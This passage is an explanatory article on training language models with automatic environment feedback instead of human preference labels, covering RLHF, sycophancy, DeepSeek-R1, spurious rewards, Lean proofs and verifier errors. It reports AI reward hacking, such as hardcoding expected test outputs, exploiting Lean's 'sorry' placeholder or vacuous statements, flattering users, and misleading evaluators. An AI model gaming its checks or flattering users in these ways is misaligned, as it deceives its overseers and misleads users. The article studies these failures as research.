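# Training AI on feedback from the environment instead of human preference labels

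## Human preference labels and the case for replacing them

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The reward is easy to compute in chess because the rules determine who won. It is often hard to compute for a language model, a program that writes text in response to requests, because many writing tasks, such as a letter of condolence, have no formula for quality.

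Developers have mostly filled that gap with people's opinions. They show someone two outputs and record which one that person thinks is better. This record is a human preference label, and training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as the core from which today's wider set of post-training methods grew. Post-training is whatever a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text.

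The alternative is environment feedback, a training signal that comes from running, checking or observing something, with no person judging the individual output. The signal might be whether a test passes, a proof checks, a forecast comes true, or a user stays. Each score costs little to produce, and some scores cover work that people cannot grade. But environment feedback can go wrong in its own ways, and people still have much to decide even though the scoring is automatic.

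### From comparisons to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled learning from human comparisons up to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the real score. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much to pay people to watch. So people judged less than 1% of what the system did, and a second model learned to predict their judgements for the rest.

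The procedure has three steps. A person first compares two outputs and picks one. In the 2017 experiments these were video clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over the average pair; with a language model they are two replies to the same request. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives any output a number r, and they choose its settings so that the gaps between the numbers predict the picks:

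P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large gap in A's favour gives nearly 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the last step, the policy (the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs) produces new outputs, the reward model scores each one, and training shifts the policy towards outputs that score well. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

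Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B to one question, and 73 prefer A. A reward model fitted to these labels scores A about 1 point higher than B, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Only the difference matters, so the rewards could be 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard result for the last step, in which the model is trained on these rewards. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model writes A 73% of the time with β = 1. With β = 3 it writes A 95% of the time, which leaves the 27 people who preferred B with almost no influence on what the model writes.

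The method worked well from the start on tasks people could see and judge. With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the real score in eight simulated robotics tasks. They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function was available, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. The method did less well on Atari games. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. When fitting the reward function to the comparisons, the researchers also allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

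### Why the labels run short

A judgement that takes four seconds costs little, but few tasks can still be judged that quickly. Judging a long program or a legal analysis carefully takes an expert's time. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of training methods that need little human labelling, argues that labelling becomes more expensive as models improve, because developers have to hire better annotators and each label teaches the model less. The labels must also compare outputs from the model being trained, which the Manning edition of Lambert's textbook names as a main difficulty, so developers need new labels when the model changes.

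The labels are also noisy. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey of RLHF (2026) describes the feedback as subjective and often heterogeneous, differing from person to person. RLHF reduces this feedback to one number. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF Book course lists what affects that number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators in a hurry may rely on superficial features, and when a form forces unsure annotators to choose, their answers may not reflect any preference.

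One experiment suggests that raters hold these preferences loosely. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice on a second page. In 200 trials, the second page showed the reply they had rejected and labelled it as their pick. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many went on to praise the wrong reply. Real labelling platforms store the first choice and don't swap replies, which weakens this as evidence against RLHF. A more worrying result from the same experiment is that participants agreed with the existing labels in a widely used public dataset only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

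Wu then deliberately flipped some labels and trained reward models on the altered data. With 10% of labels flipped, a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points, a drop few quality checks would catch. Flipping a sixth of the labels in a small model, or a third in a larger one, halved the average gap between good and bad answers. With 50% flipped, the labels carried no information, and picking the top-scoring reply out of many did no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the replies were improving.

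Random errors in human labels average out with enough labels, but systematic errors don't, and hard tasks produce systematic errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A human label can correct a model only where the model is wrong and the human is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that this was the case for only 8.9% of items in a mixed set of oversight tasks, and that combining the two judgements beat the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

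When people can't tell whether an answer is right, they reward answers that look right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises AI-written research to look correct to its judges, and that when the work is hard to supervise, the errors that survive are the ones reviewers miss. The best-studied case is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user who is mistaken. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views.

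Even a slight preference among raters for agreement can make a model endorse a false belief most of the time. In the earlier example, if A endorses the user's false belief, B corrects it, and 55 of 100 raters prefer A, the fitted reward gap is only 0.2. The trained model still chooses A 73% of the time at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, under light training pressure, agreement with false beliefs grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The effect nearly vanishes when the starting model is already sure of its answer, because its answers then hardly vary and training has little variation to amplify. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration tried.

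It is less clear whether RLHF makes models better at fooling people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that after RLHF, evaluators with three to ten minutes per item approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming problems. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the stories were cut so short in training that 86 to 88% of the questions had no findable answer, and that the reward model was not given the stories. With full stories and a newer base model, accuracy rose in training from 49% to 72%, and the sign of gaming disappeared. They re-ran only one of the setups and did not repeat the tests on people. The original team replied that limited information was part of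 a realistic design. But a policy that cannot find the right answer has little to learn except persuasion, so the reported numbers are probably weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also point out that the reward in the programming experiment used no preference labels. It was based on the two easiest tests for each problem, which makes it a case of environment feedback.

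On sycophancy, though, preference labels do differ from automatic checks. Shapira and colleagues note that if a proof checker or a set of software tests gives higher rewards to wrong answers, somebody specified the check badly, and a correct specification would remove the fault. A reward model that favours flattery, however, may accurately reflect its raters' preferences.

### Scalable oversight

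This is part of the broader problem of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge reliably or often enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem, focusing mainly on tasks that people cannot judge often enough. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers want to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has a few hours for every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

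Early work already proposed replacing scarce human judgement with sensor measurements and recognised the main drawback. Amodei and colleagues warned that these easily measured signals don't perfectly track what people care about, and that training on them makes unintended behaviour more likely. They proposed combining a frequent, imperfect signal with an occasional thorough evaluation that teaches the system when the imperfect signal is reliable. For example, a robot that sweeps a mess under the rug gets a pleased look from the user but a bad result in the inspection. If the inspection counts for enough, hiding the mess earns less reward than cleaning it up. They suggested testing the idea on simple control tasks by revealing the reward in a random 10% of attempts and seeing whether the system still learned nearly as fast.

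The term's meaning has since shifted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) still described it as training with sparse human feedback. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it means using AI to extend the reach of human judgement, for example through AI critics that point out flaws or debates between models in front of a human judge. Those methods are meant to improve human judgements. Training on environment feedback instead follows the 2016 approach of finding a signal that doesn't require a human to judge each output.

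### Environment feedback and AI feedback

Another way to reduce the need for human labels is AI feedback, in which a language model compares two outputs and its choices either train the reward model or serve directly as the score. Cao and colleagues report that this approach can match or beat RLHF, but that model judges are sensitive to irrelevant things such as the order of the two answers. Wu tested fifteen language models as judges and found that most objected when calmly told they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. But when the experimenter reported their choice correctly and they faced explicit social pressure to drop it, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time.

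AI feedback is automatic and cheap, but it is still a judgement of an output, and a model judge, like a person, can rate a wrong answer too highly because it is well written. By contrast, whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on how convincing its code looks. David Silver and Richard Sutton make a similar distinction when they call a reward "grounded" if it comes from an action's consequences rather than from a judgement made beforehand.

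In practice the two are often combined. Developers buy and build training environments, each consisting of a task, the setting in which the model acts, and a procedure that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, describe environments such as a code repository with a bug to fix, or a copy of a travel website on which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat. The scoring procedure, or verifier, may be a set of tests or a language model that grades against a written rubric. If it is a language model, the training environment provides AI feedback. When the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

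Cao and colleagues use "environment feedback" more loosely, and their survey sorts it into four kinds:

| Kind | Where the signal comes from | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | Simulated characters who talk, argue and react | Language models play a small society and discuss moral questions |
| Human shared values | Principles gathered from groups of people | A public questionnaire on the rules an AI system should follow |
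| Tool execution | The result of running something | A compiler and unit tests applied to generated code |
| Embodied environments | A physical world or a simulation of one | A household simulator that shows whether an action succeeded |

Only tool execution and embodied environments clearly fit the narrower definition. In the social simulations, the characters are themselves language models, so their reactions are AI feedback. Values collected from people are still human judgement. People judge the principles instead of each output, and someone or something, usually another model, then has to decide whether a given output follows them. The question of whose judgement it is therefore remains. Cao and colleagues point out that most projects that collect values have involved at most a few thousand participants, that a small group's values may differ from those of the public, and that voices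 on the internet may not represent most people.

Simulators have different limitations, according to the survey. A simulated kitchen allows far fewer actions than a real one, and a model that does well in one simulator may fail in another. Two other sources of environment feedback fit none of the four kinds: the event that shows whether a forecast was right, and what a user does after reading an answer.

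### Reward hacking

Each of these signals is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers want. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

The standard example is a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress, and OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, timing each lap to hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

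The mistake was to assume that scoring points meant racing, which is more or less true among human players. The game counted its points correctly, and no human label was wrong. Amodei and colleagues call this Goodhart's law, after the economist's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In their example, the amount of bleach used normally tracks how much cleaning gets done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) builds its definition on the same observation. The proxy looks reasonable across an ordinary range of behaviour, but pursuing it takes the system outside that range, where it does worse on the true objective.

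Reward hacking does not depend on the model's intent. The boat program had no concept of a designer to outwit. A language model can reason explicitly about what the scorer will reward, which is called reward seeking, and it can do this without hacking the reward.

Reward models are also proxies, and Lambert describes them as playing much the same role as the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. Hacking a reward model can lead to flattery. Researchers used scores from the environment first, and turned to preference labels partly to fix the problems those scores caused. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have stopped the boat from going in circles, and Christiano and colleagues opened their paper by complaining that hand-written reward functions often produce behaviour nobody wanted.

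### What people still decide

Even when scoring is fully automatic, people still decide which task to set, what the check measures, and which methods are allowed. In the boat race, the check measured the wrong thing, and arguably the choice of allowed methods was wrong too.

Choosing tasks takes skill. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical task, and $20,000 in rare cases. Difficulty matters because the training algorithm learns by comparing attempts that score differently, so it learns nothing from a task the model always fails or always solves. Several of the people they interviewed therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start of training. The choice of subject matters more in the long run, because a model gets better at whatever it is trained on. Developers have favoured mathematics and code partly because answers there are easy to check.

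A check seldom measures exactly what its designers intended. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass a given set of tests, and that some are much better engineered than others. The tests give them all the same score. The people interviewed named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". This work also requires human judgement, which is built into the check once, beforehand, and applied to thousands of outputs, so a mistake in it affects all of them.

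A check on the result doesn't show how the model achieved it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room is full of other things to break, and the designer wanted the robot to move the box within the limits of common sense. Similarly, a coding model might pass its tests by looking up a later version of the same project and copying the fix. Whether that is cheating or good research depends on what the task was for, which can't be determined from test results.

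## Mathematics: answer keys and proof checkers as the reward

Many mathematics problems have a short answer that a program can check in a fraction of a second, which makes them the simplest case of environment feedback. Someone records the correct answer once, and the program compares every attempt with it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces this method's name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to the training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open language models. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the method popular.

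An answer key is little help with a proof, because every step has to hold. Developers instead use a program such as Lean to check the whole argument.

### Training on an answer key

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe two models. DeepSeek trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a base model that had learned to predict text. It used reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate or preference labels. DeepSeek used a template to prompt the model to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. In mathematics, the final answer had to appear in a set place, such as inside a box, so that a simple program could find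 it. For coding problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The team decided against using reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit flaws in them during large-scale training.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the checker gives each one a reward. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the rest of its group:

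advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two match the key, so two rewards are 1 and six are 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers. If seven of the eight are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so the rarer outcome moves the model more. Earlier algorithms trained a second model to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing power.

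If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will produce at least one right answer in only about 28% of groups of 16. This helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum success rate.

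DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers per question and trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. Both figures are well above the average human contestant's. The model's answers also grew much longer as it started checking its work and trying other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these changes. Some of the improvement came from having more room to write, since accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer.

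### Why DeepSeek brought reward models back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Grading only the final answer gives a clear solution and a muddled one the same score if they reach the same answer. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, because its training had covered only tasks with checkable results.

DeepSeek built the second model, R1, by adding other kinds of training in stages. Guo and colleagues report scores after each stage. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by having a language model compare a model's answers with those of a reference model.

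| Model | What DeepSeek added | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | A fresh start from the base model, with thousands of examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Examples of both reasoning and general writing | 78.1 | 62.1 |
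| R1 | Reinforcement learning with answer checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the AIME score by 15 points and the helpfulness score by less than 6. The last stage added 25.5 points on helpfulness and 1.7 on AIME. DeepSeek introduced the reward models and the general requests together, in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. DeepSeek used them for only 400 steps because longer training on the preference-based reward risked reward hacking.

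The preferences in this stage came from another language model, so they are a form of AI feedback. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The team trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness gains call for some caution too, because the tests that show them also use language models as judges. The team collected its preference pairs with the prompt format of one such test, Arena-Hard, and R1's score on that test rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage. Some of that rise may come from training R1 to give the kind of answer that the test scores highly.

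The return of reward models shows that answer keys cover too few tasks, though they may still be accurate where they apply. Some of R1-Zero's faults could also be fixed without human preferences. To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek added another automatic reward, the share of words in the target language, and accepted slightly lower performance in exchange for more readable text. It had no such check for helpfulness. Guo and colleagues conclude that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power matter more for reasoning than large-scale human annotation. They say that scaling up the method for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is difficult to build, remains an open challenge.

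### When random rewards also work

A few months after R1-Zero, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that an improvement like R1-Zero's doesn't necessarily mean the answer key taught the model mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

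| Reward | Which answers earned it | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those that matched the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a wrong answer the untrained model favoured | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any that put something in the answer box | +13.8 |

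The coin toss is the strangest case because the reward contains no information about which answers are right. On average, each answer's advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit in GRPO called clipping, which keeps each update small. The algorithm works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the limit is 20%, further reward has no effect on a token that has become more than 20% likelier, but a penalty still does. A token that started at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while one that started at 90% can never become 20% likelier, so rewards always affect it. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. When the researchers turned clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

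This bias depends on the settings. It should be much weaker in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, because DeepSeek set the limit so loosely that a token had to become 11 times as likely to reach it.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code in its solutions, although it could not run the code. The 65% of its answers that contained code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. The researchers got much of the benefit without any training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

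That explains a good part of why the effect varied by model family. Training on noise amplifies a model's existing habits, and Qwen2.5-Math had a useful one. The Llama and OLMo models tested mostly stayed the same or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math but the incorrect reward still helped, so the Python habit isn't the whole explanation. They suggest that a wrong answer is often close to the right one, so rewarding it also reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound.

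Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math but not on Llama, and attributed them to test questions leaked into Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the models' internals and found signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo. However, it treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumed part of what it set out to prove.

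Leaked questions can't be the full explanation, because the effect also appears elsewhere. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though the model almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got gains on newly generated arithmetic problems with OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies saved at many points in its training. The early copies barely improved even when correct answers earned the reward. Later copies learned from rewards for correct answers but gained little from random rewards. In copies saved after the developers began training on selected, task-focused text, random rewards could produce large gains too.

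In their most informative experiment, Mao and colleagues took one copy of the model from just before that change and one from just after it, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier copy gained 0.6. When the later copy had written them, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. These results count against the rival explanation that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. Both copies learned from the same wrong answers, so the model's own state must matter as well.

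The prompt matters too. The researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. Picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, which the random reward was supposed to exclude, so the averages, which are much lower, are a fairer measure.

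The explanation is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are and adds no useful signal. Whatever the explanation, a higher score after training does not show that the model learned anything from the reward, because training may only have brought out an ability the model already had. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a random or otherwise spurious reward as a control.

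Rewarding correct answers does seem to add something that random rewards don't. When Qwen2.5-Math trained on correct answers, its use of Python first rose, then fell as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. With random rewards, its use of Python kept rising. Correct rewards raised its score on the 2024 AIME by 15.3 points, against 10.2 for random ones. The gap was clearer on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are too recent for the model to have seen. There, the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. So the reward signal probably both unlocks existing ability and adds to it. Guo and colleagues also describe R1-Zero's training partly as unlocking, and conclude that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

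### How Lean checks a proof

An answer key works only if somebody already knows the answer. It also gives full reward to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Developers can address the second problem by also rewarding the steps, which is called process feedback. A proof checker solves both problems because it tests the complete argument and doesn't need a known solution.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core, the kernel, treats a statement as a description of a type of object and a proof as an object of that type. Take the statement "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give this proof of it:

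`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

The proof is a function that takes a pair, containing a proof of P (`hp`) and a proof of Q (`hq`), and returns them in the opposite order. If someone wrote `⟨hp, hq⟩` on the right instead, the kernel would reject it because it has a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

People rarely write proofs in this form. They usually give Lean a series of commands, called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets an author leave a gap to fill in later. A training environment that counted a proof containing `sorry` as finished would reward the model even if it had proved nothing.

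*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls formal theorem proving the purest case of pairing an AI system with an automatic verifier. Several groups have trained provers this way, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is among the best documented.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof treats a proof as a game for one player. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and each move is a tactic. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search procedure tries the promising ones, and Lean carries out each tactic or reports an error. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, whether or not it was a good idea. A proof with 5 tactics in a row therefore scores −5 and one with 12 scores −12, which pushes the system towards short proofs. If a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts.

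Hubert and colleagues closed the obvious loopholes. The system discards any tactic that leaves a `sorry` in the proof. When it finds a complete proof, the ordinary version of Lean checks the whole file again, and another command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

AlphaProof mainly lacked problems to practise on, since people have written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language. The team therefore trained a language model to translate about 1 million problems into Lean, producing many versions of each and roughly 80 million formal statements in total. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, choosing at random which to attempt, and learned only from its successful attempts. This stage used thousands of Google's specialised chips for a total of about 80,000 chip-days, and producing the translations took about 100,000 more.

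The method still relied on human work, though nobody graded AlphaProof's millions of attempts. Before reinforcement learning began, the network trained on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library. Experts also translated the first 2,500 or so problems by hand to train the translation model.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Another Google DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof failed on the other two, both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem, while human contestants have hours. It spent those days training further on easier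 or altered versions of the problem, again with Lean checking the proofs.

### Checking what the statement means

Lean establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. Whether the statement means what its author intended is a separate question, and Lean can't answer it. Suppose someone wants a proof that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. A correct translation is:

`∀ n : ℕ, n.Prime → n > 2 → Odd n`

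In words, for every natural number n, if n is prime and greater than 2, then n is odd. Suppose the translator types `n < 2` by mistake. The smallest prime is 2, so no number meets both conditions, and the statement is true because there are no cases to check. A prover can point out the contradiction in one line, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. The model then earns its reward without having shown anything about odd primes.

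A careful reader would notice that mistake, but others are harder to see. The natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. The statement `a - b + b = a` looks true, but with a = 3 and b = 5 the left side is 5. The translation has turned a true fact into a false statement that no prover can prove.

Translation errors of this kind are common. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, a small panel of Lean experts judged the AlphaProof team's translation model on 50 representative Olympiad problems. The model translated 60% correctly overall, with 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. To improve the model during training, the team had asked AlphaProof to prove that the model's translations were equivalent to existing expert ones. This made translation a checkable task too, but only for problems that a person had already translated correctly.

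Mistranslated statements did little harm to AlphaProof's own training, because each one is still a valid problem that the system can prove or disprove, and what it learns from the proof is sound mathematics. An error in an answer key is worse because it rewards the model for a wrong answer.

Translation errors matter much more when people want to know whether a particular problem has been solved. For the Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, and one took them more than a day. Hubert and colleagues also had to correct a widely used set of test problems, because some of its statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an audit of five such benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings. These included empty statements, which made provers look better than they were, and impossible ones, which made them look worse.

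Lean greatly reduces how much people have to check. Once a long proof passes Lean's check, they can trust it without reading it. But they still have to read the theorem's statement and every definition it relies on, and for a research theorem that takes someone who knows the field.

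## What happens when the automatic checker is wrong

Few automatic checks are as reliable as Lean's. Software tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, and an answer key doesn't check the reasoning, so both accept some wrong answers. A model trained against such a check for long enough may learn to produce the wrong answers that pass.

Reward models have the same weakness, and researchers measured it there first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then trained a policy against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed the curve

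gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. The score peaks at log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies and more labels generally gave better gold scores, but further training against any fixed proxy could still do harm.

### How a rare hack takes over

Suppose a coding model has two ways of attempting a task. An honest attempt passes the tests 30% of the time, and when it passes, the program is correct. A hack, such as recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs, passes 90% of the time and is never correct. The model starts out hacking in 1% of its attempts. If h is the share of attempts that are hacks, then

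average reward = 0.3(1 − h) + 0.9h = 0.3 + 0.6h

real success = 0.3(1 − h)

Training favours whichever method passes more often. We can assume for simplicity that the odds of hacking, h/(1 − h), grow by a factor of e^(0.6t), where 0.6 is the gap between the two pass rates and t is the amount of training in arbitrary units. Preference training similarly multiplied each answer's probability by e^(βr), with β in place of t. The odds start at 1 to 99, so hacks make up half of all attempts at t = ln(99)/0.6 ≈ 7.7.

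| Training (t) | Share of attempts that are hacks | Average reward | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.306 | 0.297 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.360 | 0.270 |
| 7.7 | 50% | 0.600 | 0.150 |
| 12 | 93% | 0.859 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 99% | 0.896 | 0.002 |

Average reward approaches 0.9 while real success approaches 0. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model had become almost three times as good. Even a developer who measured real success might miss the hacking early on, because by t = 4 it has become ten times as common while real success has dropped by less than three percentage points.

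Under this rule, making the hack rarer at the start delays it only slightly. If it begins at 0.01% of attempts instead of 1%, it reaches half of attempts at t ≈ 15.4. The delay is longer if the model has one adjustable number for each method and training follows the gradient of average reward. A rare hack then gets little reinforcement because the model seldom tries it, and it doesn't reach half until t ≈ 90. Real success still ends up near zero. A hack stays harmless only if the model never tries it, because then it never earns a reward.

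### When reward rises and correctness falls

Honest attempts never improve in that example, but in real training they usually do, so reward and correctness can rise together for a while. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when the two diverge. They divide answers into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and wrong ones that it rejects. They call every accepted wrong answer a hack, regardless of how the model arrived at it. They assume the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

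Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the average reward is p and correctness is p(1 − q). Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the model's parameters move continuously in whatever direction raises p fastest. This leaves out the randomness and finite steps of real training. Under gradient flow the reward can't fall, but correctness falls whenever

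p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises)

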